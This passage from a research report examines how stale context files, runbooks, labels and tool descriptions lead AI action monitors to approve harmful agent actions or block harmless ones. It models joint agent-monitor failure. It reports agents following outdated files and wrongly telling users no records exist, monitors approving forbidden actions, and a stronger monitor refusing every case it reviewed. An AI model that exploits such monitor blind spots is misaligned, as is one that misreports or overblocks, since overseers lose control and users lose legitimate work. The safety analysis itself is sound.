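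Ghimire and Damian found that 59% of the stale claims they could date had gone stale within a month, and they conclude that staleness comes early. Their short observation period weakens this conclusion, because they followed the typical file for only 67 days and could hardly have seen a claim go stale after a year. If claims continued to go stale at 1% a month, about 11% would do so in a year, and if repairs also continued at the same rate, about 4–5% would remain uncorrected. Tan and colleagues found outdated references several years old in README files, which suggests that old errors do accumulate.

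#### Dependency rules

A keyword search returned 1,645 sentences that might contain dependency rules. Claude Opus 5.5 sorted them and translated the rules into a form that a program could test, and the first author reviewed every translation. Of these sentences, 357 contained dependency rules, and about half of those were specific enough to check. They yielded 184 distinct rules from 115 projects. An ordinary program tested each rule against the import statements in the code as it stood on the day the rule was written and at the end of the study.

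The program flagged 51 rules as already broken on the day of writing. Human review confirmed 33 of them, or 18% of all 184 rules. In most of the other 18, the translated rule didn't match the intended meaning, for example because the project had listed exceptions in a separate file. A second reviewer with no other role in the study accepted 49 of the first author's 51 labels.

The 18% figure is probably too low. The researchers examined 40 of the 129 rules that had passed and found that the program had missed a violation in 5. If that proportion holds for all 129, the program missed about 16 broken rules, which raises the share of broken rules to roughly a quarter. This is only a rough correction because the sample is small.

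Staleness explained almost none of the mismatches. Of the 51 flagged rules, 50 were still broken at the end of the study, and only 4 of the 184 rules went from intact to broken during it. In 26 of the 33 confirmed cases, all the code that broke the rule was older than the project's first context file. The teams had evidently written down the architecture they wanted without changing the old code.

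Reviewers confirmed only 14 new violations among 7,480 commits that could have broken a rule. Commits with visible traces of a coding agent broke rules about 1.8 times as often as others, but with so few cases the difference could easily be due to chance.

#### Why a broken rule differs from a wrong path

Unlike a path claim, which is either true or false, a rule can be false as a description of the code and still be the right instruction for new code. One project's file had a rule against agents importing a certain interface library because "we are actively removing it". The code contained 132 such imports on the day of writing and 74 at the end of the study, so the rule was working. Another project banned a standard Go package from its business code, which imported it 107 times at both the start and the end. Both rules looked equally "broken" on the first day, and telling them apart required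 the later counts.

A monitor can reach a right or wrong verdict from the same rule, depending on the action. A third project's context file stated that nothing should depend on the legacy package `pkg/og/`, but the code still imported it 21 times. If an agent proposes new code that uses the package, the monitor has good reason to block it. If the agent proposes to delete the package, a monitor that reads the rule as a fact may conclude that nothing needs it. A freshness check based on the document's history would not help, because the mismatch had existed since the rule was written.

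### Why the figures range from 1% to 85%

| Source | What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Treude and Baltes | Names in context files | 1.27% stale |
| Ghimire and Damian | Path claims in context files | 2.2% wrong |
| Ghimire and Damian | Path claims in READMEs | 3.5% wrong |
| Tan and colleagues | Names in READMEs and wikis of popular projects | 3.9% outdated |
| Feilkas and colleagues | Dependencies in the code of three company systems | 9–19% not allowed by the document |
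| Ghimire and Damian | Dependency rules in context files | At least 18% broken when written |
| Treude and Baltes | Repositories with at least one stale name | 23.0% |
| Tan and colleagues | Popular projects with at least one outdated name | 28.9% |
| vFunction | Respondents without fully aligned documentation | 56% |
| Wohlrab and colleagues | Practitioners who know of any inconsistency | 85% |

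Much of the variation in reported rates comes from the unit being counted. Tan and colleagues' data give 3.9% per reference and 28.9% per project, while Treude and Baltes's data give 1.27% and 23.0%. Both ways of counting are equally correct, but a monitor's verdict usually depends on only the one or two statements that bear on the proposed action. The per-reference rate is therefore the better starting point for estimating how often a verdict rests on an error.

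But that rate is an average, and a monitor's risk varies. Errors cluster in certain projects, and a statement becomes outdated only when somebody changes what it describes. In the weeks after a migration like the shop's, statements about the migrated database are far more likely than average to be wrong, and people may well be asking agents to clean up the old resources then.

Documents seem to be least reliable about relationships between parts of a system. Both the high figure for rules in context files and the many missing permissions at Munich Re concern such relationships. Names and paths are easy to check and correct, and an agent that follows a wrong path usually gets an error message, whereas it can ignore a rule for months without one. The two studies counted different things, so this is a pattern in the evidence and not a measured difference.

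Surveys report even higher rates because people answer about everything they know of, including data flows and deployment, and one flaw is enough for a yes. A measured rate of 2% for paths is consistent with a reported rate of 56% for whole companies. If a company has hundreds of documented statements, even a small error rate makes it unlikely for all of them to match the code.

These studies don't show whether companies do worse than open-source projects, because none applied the same test to both. The industrial documents were mostly diagrams and prose from the start of a project, and few of the people who wrote them remained. The context files were newer, and agents had helped write about a quarter of them. Either difference could explain a gap in the rates even if both groups worked equally carefully.

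All of these studies also sampled documents that people wrote for developers or for agents. Of these, CLAUDE.md is the closest to a monitor's own material, because both Claude Code's agent and its monitor read it. Ghimire and Damian's program failed to find 5.0% of the path claims in CLAUDE.md files, close to the 5.3% for all context files. But a wrong path seldom makes a deletion dangerous. The monitor in the shop needed information about which database served customers, and neither a search for missing names nor a check of import statements can establish that.

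## How often are runbooks, labels and tool descriptions wrong?

Of these documents, only tool descriptions have a measured error rate. In a large 2026 study of public MCP servers, about 11% of the tools that had a description didn't match it. The figures for runbooks count complaints or unclear steps, not wrong documents. The closest evidence for cloud tags comes from audits of equipment inventories, which record something different.

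### Runbooks

Microsoft has more than 50,000 troubleshooting guides, its name for runbooks. Shetty, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *AutoTSG*, collected the feedback that engineers left on them over four months. They had 428 comments on 394 guides and put each comment in a single category:

| Category | Comments | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | 138 | 32% | "please provide examples" |
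| Broken link | 57 | 13% | "use cases links are broken" |
| Incorrect | 48 | 11% | "steps didn't work" |
| Hard to read | 44 | 10% | "confusing terminology" |
| Hard to use or badly formatted | 43 | 10% | "badly formatted query" |
| Empty | 31 | 7% | "this page is empty" |
| Outdated | 28 | 7% | "still using visualstudio instead of ado" |
| Irrelevant or other | 39 | 9% | "nothing useful here" |

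The 7% for outdated guides is probably too low, even as a share of complaints. A link or a step often stops working because something changed, but an engineer during an incident may notice only that it fails and report it as a broken link or incorrect content. Together with outdated content, those two categories make up 31% of the comments.

None of these percentages measures how many of the company's guides have problems. Engineers commented on fewer than 1% of the guides, and 86% of the comments came with a thumbs-down, so the sample is mostly guides that someone disliked. The study does show that engineers complain about missing information more often than about false information. Missing information is also harder for a monitor to detect, because nothing in the text indicates that a warning or a precondition is absent.

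Microsoft's researchers don't seem to have a newer count. *FixItFlow* (Unnikrishnan, Goel and colleagues, 2026) still uses the 2022 shares to motivate a tool that writes guides from records of past incidents. The tool may include a command only if an engineer typed exactly that command during an incident. Even so, only 11 of 26 engineers gave the generated guides one of the top two ratings for factual accuracy. A command copied exactly can still be wrong if the system it ran on has since changed, but the ratings don't show whether that was the problem.

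*StepFly* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 92 guides from nine Microsoft teams. Two annotators read each guide line by line for problems that would prevent a language model from following it. Unclear or imprecise instructions made up 37% of the problems. Another 27% concerned database queries, often because the guide's author had written in a fixed value such as a time range. The researchers concluded that most of the guides were not ready for automation, even though they had picked guides that engineers used often.

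*StepFly*'s classification scheme has no category for outdated content. A query that still contains the dates of an old incident counts as a problem, but a clear instruction to restart a server that no longer exists might not. *StepFly* therefore measures whether a model could follow a guide, but a monitor also needs the guide to be accurate.

An example from *Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents* (2023) shows how a guide can become outdated without containing a false sentence. Microsoft had released a new table for diagnosing a certain kind of message failure, but the guide for those failures didn't mention it at first. An engineer following the guide would only have lost time, whereas a monitor that allowed only the documented steps would have blocked a sensible query of the new table.

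#### Amazon and Huawei

In *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*, an Amazon study, D'Antonio and Xie (2025) worked with a team of eight on-call engineers through 232 incidents. An agent used the runbooks to give a first assessment of each incident. In the second half of the study, it also compared that assessment with what had actually resolved the incident and suggested edits to the runbooks. The engineers' three main complaints about the runbooks were that the documentation was too sparse, disorganised and too vague.

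*Operational Runbooks as Living Documents* (D'Antonio, Xie and Guo, 2026) describes a collection of runbooks that grew from 57 to 78 documents over 17 weeks. During that time, words such as "may" and "likely" became about 10% more frequent, and the share of direct instructions fell by 23%. The paper explicitly takes no position on whether this is better or worse. A team can evidently review every change to its runbooks and still not know what share of them is correct.

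*Mind the Gap*, which describes a system at Amazon, comes closer to measuring an error rate, though for customer documentation rather than runbooks. An agent drafted answers to support tickets using only the documentation, and three language models compared its statements with the engineers' replies. The replies addressed 302 of the statements and contradicted 57 of those (19%). Most of these errors concerned operational details that the documentation lacked. In one case, a user asked why an analysis job had disappeared, and the agent offered plausible explanations from the documents. A scheduled patch had actually reset the machine, and the restarted job was subject to a time limit that no document mentioned.

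The 19% suggests that a careful reader who has only the documents will often be wrong about the state of a running service. It is not the share of documents that were wrong, since the agent may have misread some correct ones. The agent was answering questions, but a monitor that sees no tool results is in much the same position.

In *Characterizing and Mitigating Anti-patterns of Alerts in Industrial Cloud Systems*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2022) surveyed 18 on-call engineers at Huawei Cloud, and only four found the current operating procedures helpful. This is a small sample of opinions, and a procedure can be unhelpful without being wrong.

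None of these studies took a random sample of runbooks and compared each step with the live system. One likely reason is that the obvious way to test a runbook is to carry it out, and many steps restart or change production services.

### Labels and inventories

None of the studies here measures how often cloud tags are wrong, but the Huawei survey covers a related label, the severity level on an alert. Of the 18 engineers, 16 said that misleading severity levels affect their diagnosis. Yang and colleagues point out that the right level can change when the system does, especially when engineers make it more tolerant of faults. An alert may still be labelled "critical" after the system has become able to handle the failure by itself.

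The NARA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NARA's Information Technology Inventory* (2026) examined the US National Archives' inventory tracking system, which held over 25,000 records. More than 2,500 records lacked an asset tag (the identifier of a physical device, not a cloud tag). More than 19,000, or 78%, had no user listed. Some equipment was still assigned to people who had left the agency.

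The bad data came largely from an incomplete and inaccurate export of the records, which a contractor supplied when its engagement ended in 2022. The agency loaded the export without a timely check. A monthly comparison of departing staff with equipment records should have caught some of the errors, but nobody did it from January to April 2025, and the written procedures didn't mention it.

Most of these counts are of missing values. A blank field is safer for a monitor than a wrong one, because software can flag a blank for human review. The audit does not report how many completed fields were wrong, which is the figure that matters most for false approvals.

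Other audits describe similar problems with less detail:

- The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found incomplete and outdated records in the US Justice Department's inventory of information systems. Most of the deficiencies were minor, but two systems were in the wrong category.
- The Environmental Protection Agency had no complete and accurate inventory of its information systems, according to FedScoop's *EPA watchdog finds lack of IT systems inventory, software asset management data*.
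- In an older audit, the Interior Department could not locate about 18% of a sample of 2,500 computers. eWeek's *Department of Interior Computers Missing, Report Finds* adds that more than 97% of the missing computers belonged to one bureau, the Fish and Wildlife Service.

The Interior figures show the same clustering as the outdated references in open-source projects. The Fish and Wildlife Service's rate is far above 18%, while the rate for the rest of the department is far below it.

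Companies often keep a configuration management database, which lists their hardware and software and how the parts depend on each other. BetaNews' *Nearly half of enterprises face increased cost* reports a YouGov survey in which 56% of companies said theirs was 85% accurate or less. Oomnitza, a vendor, commissioned the survey. The respondents were also estimating, since they would presumably have corrected any entries they knew were wrong.

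I would not apply any of these rates to environment labels. An equipment inventory mainly records what exists and who has it, but the monitor in the shop needed information about how a database was being used. That use can change in an afternoon, without a purchase or handover that would prompt someone to update a record.

### Infrastructure defined in code

Many teams describe their servers, databases and tags in files, and a tool such as Terraform creates the resources from them. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes three versions of the same infrastructure: the team's configuration files, the state file where Terraform records what it created, and the cloud provider's report of what exists now. When these disagree, engineers call it configuration drift. According to *RIVA* (2026), drift can begin when the tool creates a resource incorrectly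 without reporting an error, or later, when someone makes an emergency fix by hand or automatic scaling changes a setting.

How often this happens is unclear. Bhagvanthakur (2026), in *Demo*, tested a drift detector called tfdrift on 847 cloud resources, but the 62 differences were ones the author had introduced. For the natural rate, the paper relies on a vendor's report that two thirds of organisations see drift every week. As with the surveys on architecture documents, a company counts towards that figure even if it has only one difference anywhere.

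tfdrift puts changes to tags, labels and descriptions in the lowest of its four tiers, on the grounds that outside automation often changes them and that they have little operational significance. That ranking is sensible for a tool meant to spare engineers needless alerts, but a tag matters a great deal if a monitor uses it to decide whether an agent may delete a database. Engineers who are shown only the top two tiers would not see that the tag had changed.

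Even a perfect drift detector would have missed the shop's error. It compares the tag in the configuration file with the tag on the live database, and both were "staging". The tag did not match how the database was used, and neither record contains that information.

### Tool descriptions

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared what tools do with how their developers describe them. They collected 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers that use MCP, the standard for connecting models to tools. By "description" they mean everything about the tool that the model sees, namely its name, its text and the format of its inputs. A tool is inconsistent if it meets either of these conditions:

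`described functions ≠ actual functions`

`actual side effects ⊄ described side effects`

The symbol ⊄ means "not all contained in". The second condition works in one direction only, so an undisclosed side effect counts but a warning about a side effect that never occurs doesn't. The study therefore tells us more about possible false approvals than about false blocks. Shi and colleagues divide the inconsistencies into seven types:

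| Type | Description | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared function | "Search local files by name." | Also searches cloud storage |
| Overclaimed function | "Search local and cloud files by name." | Searches local files only |
| Misclaimed function | A local weather forecast | Looks up exchange rates |
| Ambiguous function | "Process local files." | Searches files by name |
| Undeclared use of resources | "Search local files by name." | First builds an index of the whole disk |
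| Undeclared change of state | Saves generated code to a file | Also makes the file executable |
| Undeclared data flow | "Search local files by name." | Also sends the search term to a remote server |

#### How the checker works

The researchers' program, DCIChecker, analyzes the source code without running it. It finds each tool and extracts its description, then gathers the function that runs when a model calls the tool, the project's own helper functions up to three calls deep, and any sensitive operations such as network requests.

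Claude Sonnet 4.5 then compares the description with the code under two separate prompts, one to judge whether they are consistent and one to judge whether they are inconsistent. If its answers conflict, it uses a third prompt to weigh the reasons and decide.

The wording of the prompt made a large difference. On 400 real tools that people had also checked, the first prompt alone found only 47% of the inconsistencies. The second found all of them, but 21% of its alarms were false. The full procedure found 97.46%, and 96.00% of its alarms were correct. When a model checks documents with a single prompt, the result is likely to depend on the wording.

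#### What it found

DCIChecker flagged 1,907 tools, which is 9.93% of all 19,200 tools, or 11.20% of the 17,030 that had a usable description. The other 2,170 had no description, some perhaps because their developers didn't realise that the software takes the description from a comment in the code.

The true rate is probably somewhat higher. Half of the 400 checked tools were flagged and half were unflagged, but in the full collection unflagged tools are about eight times as common as flagged ones. People found 5 inconsistent tools among the 200 unflagged ones. If that share (2.5%) holds for all 15,123 unflagged tools, the checker missed about 380, and the rate among described tools rises to about 13%. The checker's detection rate would then be about 83% instead of 97%. These estimates are imprecise because they rest on only five cases.

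Like outdated references, inconsistent tools cluster. At least one appeared on 35% of the servers, but 8% of the servers accounted for 60% of the cases. Tools on the same server often had the same type of problem, probably because their developers had followed the same template or writing habits.

Overclaimed functions were the most common type, at 35% of cases. This suggests that many descriptions were wrong when written, because the developer described a tool that was only planned. But the study looked at each tool at only one point in time, so it can't separate descriptions that were wrong from the start from those that became outdated.

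Some of these types matter more to a monitor than others. A tool that searches fewer places than described will usually just disappoint the user. Undeclared side effects are more serious, and they made up 25% of the cases, or about 3% of all described tools. Some overclaims are also serious. One tool for submitting orders to an exchange was described as requiring the user's explicit approval first, but its code submitted the order directly. A monitor that relied on the description could allow the call on the assumption that a person would still have to confirm it.

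These figures come from public servers written in Python, and the researchers counted every tool equally, regardless of how many people used it. Tools that a company maintains for its own agents may be documented more or less accurately. The study also didn't cover annotations such as `readOnlyHint`. Still, systems such as Sapien rely on tools behaving as documented, and about one in nine of these public tools would not.

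### Rules about a tool's inputs

An accurate description can still fail to prevent a wrong call. Suppose a search service accepts only certain job titles. Software can reject any other title if the developers list the allowed ones in the schema, the machine-readable definition of the inputs, but a restriction stated only in prose depends on someone reading it. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined 2,501 public API definitions and found that 40.1% contained at least one restriction that was only in the prose, though at most 2.4% of the individual inputs had one.

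The researchers then tested live services from 27 vendors. For each input, they sent one query without it, one with a valid value and one with a slightly wrong value, such as a synonym. If the wrong value gave the same results as leaving the input out, the service had ignored the wrong value. In one search for people by seniority and company size, `vp` returned 28,417 results, while `vice_president` returned no results and no error. When the company size was written as `51-200` instead of `51,200`, the service dropped that filter and returned 160,884 results.

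When the restriction was only in prose, 44 of 61 wrong calls failed silently in one of these ways, compared with none of 111 when the schema contained it. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) cites these figures as counts of constraints, but they are counts of test calls, and the whole experiment covered only 71 inputs.

The zero is less surprising given that all the calls went through Monid, an intermediary that checks them against the schema. Monid's check produced 110 of the 111 rejections before the vendor received anything. The result shows that automatic checks work when the schema gives them something to check against, but it doesn't show that vendors handle those inputs well. Li, Guo and colleagues disclose that they are affiliated with Monid. The 44 silent failures are more informative because they show what the vendors' own systems did, although the sample was limited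 to cheap, read-only services.

In the same study's tests of agents, one input had 18 known accepted values, but its description gave only one, as an example. In all 88 attempts, the agents chose a value that the service didn't accept. After the researchers listed the values in the schema, none of 89 attempts failed. When a search came back empty, the agents told the user in 41% of cases that no such records existed.

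Documents for the same service sometimes contradict each other. Xu and colleagues found this in the API reference and two MCP servers for Todoist, a task manager, where some parts list priority 1 as the highest and others list priority 4. A monitor that reads only one of these documents can't tell that another reverses the order.

A silently ignored filter could mislead a monitor more seriously than an empty search misleads an agent. The monitor judges a call by its text, so it could approve `delete_orders(status="test")` as narrow and harmless. If the service doesn't recognise "test" and drops the filter, the call deletes every order. *SilentProbe* tested no deletions, so it is unknown how often services that change data ignore filters in this way.

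## How does an outdated document lead to a wrong verdict?

The right verdict on an action depends on the system's current state, but a monitor relies on a description of that state, so an error in the description can lead to a wrong verdict.

Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, model a monitor as a program that predicts the state an action would lead to and then checks that state against a policy. With `s` for the live state and `a` for the action, the correct verdict is:

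`policy(effect(s, a))`

A monitor that relies on reference documents has only a written version of each part, marked here with a prime:

`policy′(effect′(s′, a))`

The label on the shop's database is part of `s′`, a tool description is part of `effect′`, and a rule in a context file is part of `policy′`. An error in any of them can change the verdict.

Many mismatches don't affect the verdict, however. If the shop's agent is only trying to read the size of `shop-staging`, the monitor should allow it whether the database holds test data or customers' orders. *StateWise* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction for the notes that agents keep between tasks, calling a note "decision-critical" if changing or removing it would change the agent's next action. A wrong note causes a failure only if the agent acts differently than it would with the correct note and the result is incorrect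 or unsafe. In the paper's example, an outdated note lists a code branch as unprotected, so the agent proposes a force push, which can overwrite other people's work. With the correct note, it would open a pull request and let someone review the change.

The same test works for monitors, with the verdict in place of the agent's action. A claim in a document is decisive for an action if the monitor's verdict depends on it. Researchers could measure this by keeping the action and the live state fixed, changing the document, and counting the verdicts that change. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) uses a similar count for filters that judge the safety of text, where adding harmless background documents shouldn't change the filter's judgment. For action monitors, a low count isn't good in itself, because a monitor that ignored its documents would score zero.

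### Leveson's process models

Safety engineers described this problem long before AI agents existed. Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) starts from the idea that every controller, human or software, acts on a model of the process it controls. Accidents often happen when that model differs from the process's actual state. In one example, an aircraft's computer had not registered that the plane had landed, so it overrode the pilots' attempts to brake.

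Leveson explains that a process model can be wrong from the start or become wrong later, when feedback is missing, incorrect or late. Documents can likewise be wrong when written or become stale. She calls a change in one part of a system without the necessary changes in other parts "asynchronous evolution", which is what happened in the shop's migration.

A controller needs a goal, a way to affect the process it controls, a model of that process, and a way to find out its current state. Claude Code's monitor has rules that set its goal, the ability to block actions, and documents that serve as its model of the system. But it receives few tool results, so it largely lacks a way to find out the system's current state. Better reasoning can't fully make up for this because, as Leveson writes, "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel".

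*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) applies the account to the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Tests had once shown that the catalyst in a reactor did not react with ethylbenzene, the liquid operators used to warm the reactor. The composition of the catalyst later changed, but nobody repeated the tests. During a restart, the two substances reacted, the pressure rose, and the reactor exploded. The safety devices had worked as designed until then. Operators and designers both believed a runaway reaction was impossible, so neither group could correct the other.

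Researchers have begun to apply this framework to AI, as in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026). *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) classes a control action as unsafe if it is missing, causes a hazard, comes at the wrong time or lasts for the wrong duration. If the control action is a block, a false approval is a missing block, and a false block can cause a hazard by stopping an urgent repair. The framework helps classify these errors but doesn't measure how often they happen.

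### Four kinds of failure

The monitor's notes list a storage bucket as a cache that the shop can rebuild at any time. The finance team has since started keeping invoices there. An agent asks to empty the bucket, and the monitor allows it.

**The trusted list is missing a new service.** The shop signs a contract with a new delivery company but doesn't add it to the list, whose existing entries are all correct. When an agent tries to send the company the day's addresses, the monitor finds customer data going to an unknown host and blocks the action.

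An outdated document may leave out a fact the monitor needs. For example, if the notes don't mention that the nightly backup runs on an old test server, the monitor finds no reason to object when an agent asks to shut that server down.

Missing rules account for most of the false approvals that Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They ran Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 routine operations tasks, such as deleting old files or cancelling jobs. The agents proposed 143 actions that the benchmark did not permit, and the monitors approved 54% to 93% of them, depending on the product. In 132 of the 143 cases, the rule the action broke appeared neither in the user's request nor in any earlier tool output.

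The researchers then added one sentence to each request stating which environment, owner and component the agent could touch. The miss rates on the same actions fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and false blocks became rarer. These sentences were complete and correct because the researchers derived them from the benchmark's answers. The benchmark deliberately leaves the scope of its requests vague, so the original miss rates are probably higher than in ordinary use.

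An outdated document may contain a rule that the system no longer needs. For example, a runbook forbids restarting the order-processing program during the day, because a restart once lost unsaved orders. The program now saves every order immediately, so the reason for the rule is gone, although every name in it is still correct. When the program stalls at noon, an agent proposes a restart, the monitor blocks it, and the shop stays down.

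### From false blocks to broad exceptions

A false block can lead to false approvals later. After the monitor blocks the new delivery company three times, an engineer may write "sending customer data to delivery services is fine" instead of adding that one company to the list. The exception then covers every delivery service, including any whose contract has ended.

*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) warns that frustrated users may grant broader permissions or turn a guardrail off, though its experiments didn't test this. Anthropic reports that many Claude Code users who approved actions by hand had set up blanket allow rules for convenience.

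The evidence is better for people who manage access to servers. *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (2017) found that administrators often work around a denial by trial and error and end up granting too much access. Shen, Shan and Zhou report in *Improving Logging to Reduce Permission Over-Granting Mistakes* that such insecure changes resolved 38.1% of the access problems in a study of administrators' forums and mailing lists. People tend to post about difficult problems, so the share in everyday work may be lower.

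Shen and colleagues also tested a remedy by giving 32 administrators six real access problems, some with the software's original error messages and some with messages that identified details such as the responsible setting. The original messages led to 27 insecure fixes and the improved messages to 1. The improved messages also cut diagnosis time by 64% on average. A monitor could likewise report which entry, or which missing entry, led to a block. Claude Code usually returns just the name of the rule, which gives an engineer little help in finding the document to correct.

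Monitors sometimes block harmless actions even when the documentation contains no error. In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026), whose company makes such a gate, tested 23 blocking rules on synthetic agent actions. When each rule had a one-sentence definition, the eight leading models interrupted 12–32% of harmless actions. Adding examples of what each rule did and didn't cover cut one model's rate of false interruptions from 30.6% to 4.8% and raised the share of hazards it detected from 89.3% to 98.2%. Short rules may therefore lead people to seek exceptions even before the rules are out of date.

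### How much do wrong claims raise the miss rate?

A simple calculation shows how the error rate of documents could affect false approvals. Let `s` be the share of harmful actions for which the decisive claim is wrong. Assume that the monitor misses 17% of harmful actions when the claim is correct and 90% when it is wrong. The overall miss rate is then:

`0.17 × (1 − s) + 0.90 × s`

| Assumed share of wrong claims | Miss rate | Share of misses that involve a wrong claim |
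|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17% | 0% |
| 2% | 18% | 10% |
| 5% | 21% | 22% |
| 18% | 30% | 54% |

Every input here is an assumption. The 17% is Anthropic's miss rate from spring 2026, but nobody checked whether the documents in those 52 cases were correct. The 2% and 18% resemble the error rates for file paths and dependency rules in context files, but neither kind of claim concerns whether a database is disposable. No direct measurement supports the 90%. Yang and colleagues found rates slightly below or above 90% for two products when a rule was missing, but they did not test incorrect rules.

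The result depends heavily on the 90% figure when many claims are wrong. If 18% of claims are wrong, using 50% instead lowers the miss rate from 30% to 23%. The same change hardly affects the miss rate when only 2% of claims are wrong.

Wrong documents matter relatively more as monitors improve. Suppose a monitor misses only 2% of harmful actions when the document's claim is correct, but still misses 90% when it is wrong. If 2% of claims are wrong, the overall miss rate is 3.8%, and almost half of the misses involve a wrong claim. Improving the monitor's reasoning further would then achieve little unless it also helped the monitor recognise wrong claims.

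### When the agent and the monitor share a document

The first calculation covers only the monitor, but a wrong document that the agent reads too, such as CLAUDE.md, can also make the agent more likely to propose a harmful action. Assume the following rates:

| | Document correct | Document wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks | 95% | 5% |
| Agent proposes a harmful action | 2% | 80% |
| Monitor misses that action | 17% | 90% |

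Both fail in about 3.9% of tasks:

`0.95 × 0.02 × 0.17 + 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.90 ≈ 0.039`

Someone who knew only the averages would expect far fewer failures. The agent proposes a harmful action in 5.9% of all tasks, and the monitor's average miss rate across correct and wrong documents is 20.65%. If the two kinds of error were independent, both would occur in only 1.2% of tasks:

`0.059 × 0.2065 ≈ 0.012`

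The monitor therefore prevents about a third of the agent's harmful actions when the two share a document, compared with about four fifths if their errors were independent. The 5% of tasks with a wrong document account for 92% of the joint failures. An evaluation that used only correct documents would give a miss rate of 17%, but the monitor would miss about 66% of the harmful actions this agent actually proposes.

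These inputs are also assumptions, and the agent's 80% is probably too high for many kinds of document. The direction is plausible because agents do follow outdated text. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) describes Claude Code following an outdated file while pointing out that the code contradicted it. Following outdated text also doesn't always produce an error message. In most of Mehtiyev and colleagues' runs with an outdated test command, the command ran no tests but the shell reported success.

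Solko-Breslin and colleagues give a simple example of the same mistake in probability. If a tool for removing personal data fails with probability *p*, running it twice on the same file leaves the risk at *p*, because the tool misses the same names both times. Multiplying the two probabilities would wrongly give *p*². Solko-Breslin and colleagues recommend calculating the worst case when nobody knows how two errors are related. If only the average rates are known for the agent and monitor above, the worst case is 5.9%, where the monitor catches nothing.

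Using separate documents helps only if their errors are independent, which was not true of the shop's label and the monitor's notes. Checking where a document came from doesn't solve this either, because, as Peng and colleagues point out, an authentic record from a trustworthy source can be out of date even when there is no attacker. They add that blocking one action leaves the wrong record in place, so the agent may propose a similar action in its next task. A monitor that misses 90% of such actions would probably approve one of the next few attempts even if it blocked the first.

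### Why the average error rate can mislead

Leveson observes that accidents usually follow some kind of change. Change makes documents outdated and creates clean-up work for agents, so the error rate among the claims used to judge real actions can differ greatly from the average over all claims.

Suppose a tenth of a system has changed recently, 11% of the claims about this part are wrong, and 1% of the claims about the rest are wrong. On average, 2% of claims are wrong. But if half of all risky actions concern the recently changed part, the decisive claim is wrong for 6% of risky actions, three times the average. Under the assumptions of the first calculation, the monitor's miss rate would be 21% instead of 18%.

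Vague requests may have a similar effect. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, when the user named the target, none of the requests to Claude Code or Codex led the agent to exceed its permission, and 3% of those to Qwen Code did. For the vaguest requests, the figures were 31% for both Claude Code and Qwen Code and 75% for Codex. When a request is as vague as "cut the cloud bill", more also depends on the documents.

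Errors could also concentrate where responsibility is divided. Leveson cites a study of the steel industry in which 67% of technical incidents with material damage happened in areas where activities overlapped, although these areas made up a small part of the total. A database that one team runs and another team documents for the monitor is a comparable case.

The average could also overstate the relevant error rate. People and agents use some claims every day, so somebody is likely to notice and correct an error in them quickly. If most risky actions depend on such claims, the relevant error rate is below the average. None of the studies of document errors weighted claims by how often they determine the verdict on an action, so it is unknown whether the relevant rate is above or below the average, or by how much.

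### Does general caution limit the damage?

One objection to these calculations is that a capable monitor should hesitate to approve deleting any database, however it is labeled. Such a monitor would miss far fewer than 90% of the harmful actions that look safe because a document is wrong.

Yang and colleagues' results give this objection only limited support. When they replaced the model behind Claude Code's monitor with a stronger one, Claude Opus 5.5, misses fell from 10 to 1 of 24. But the stronger model refused to give a verdict in all 197 cases that reached its second, more careful check, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. Misses fell because the monitor blocked more actions of every kind, and false blocks rose from 23 to 134 of 224 harmless actions. In a separate comparison using nine models, the configuration that best distinguished permitted from forbidden actions still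 missed 29% of the forbidden ones and blocked 30% of the permitted ones.

Adding a second, more cautious reviewer can have the same drawback. Jing and colleagues put a second model after one that had wrongly approved 1 of 448 forbidden requests. It blocked that request but also 171 lawful ones. If people respond to such blocks by writing broad exceptions, they will lose some of the added caution.

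The monitor's caution also depends on how dangerous an action appears, which it may judge from the document. Codex's monitor rates both the authorisation for an action and its risk. In one of Yang and colleagues' runs with explicit rules, it gave 76 forbidden actions a low authorisation rating. It blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk. For 15 of these approvals, its explanation described the action as reversible, limited or small. A document that describes customers' orders as test data could lower the risk rating in the same way, making the monitor less cautious about actions that affect real orders.

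Caution works better when the danger is visible in the command itself, or when a rule applies regardless of the description. Claude Code's default rule on deletions applied that way in the shop until the company added its exception for staging databases.

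## What do models do in experiments when a document is out of date?

Coding agents mostly follow the outdated document. In several experiments from 2026, agents acted on outdated text in most runs where their task needed the information, and some did so while pointing out that the code contradicted it. The damage depended largely on whether acting on the text produced an error that the agent could see. The evidence on action monitors is indirect, because nobody appears to have published an experiment that gives a monitor a wrong reference document and counts its wrong verdicts.

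### Commands and paths that no longer work

Mehtiyev and colleagues found three outdated lines in the context files of active open-source projects. One gave the test command for pyflow, one gave the location of a file in cog (a tool for packaging machine-learning models), and one listed the steps for adding a component to aghub (a Rust project). Each line was correct until somebody moved the code. The maintainers had since edited the files 2, 13 and 4 times, respectively, without correcting those lines.

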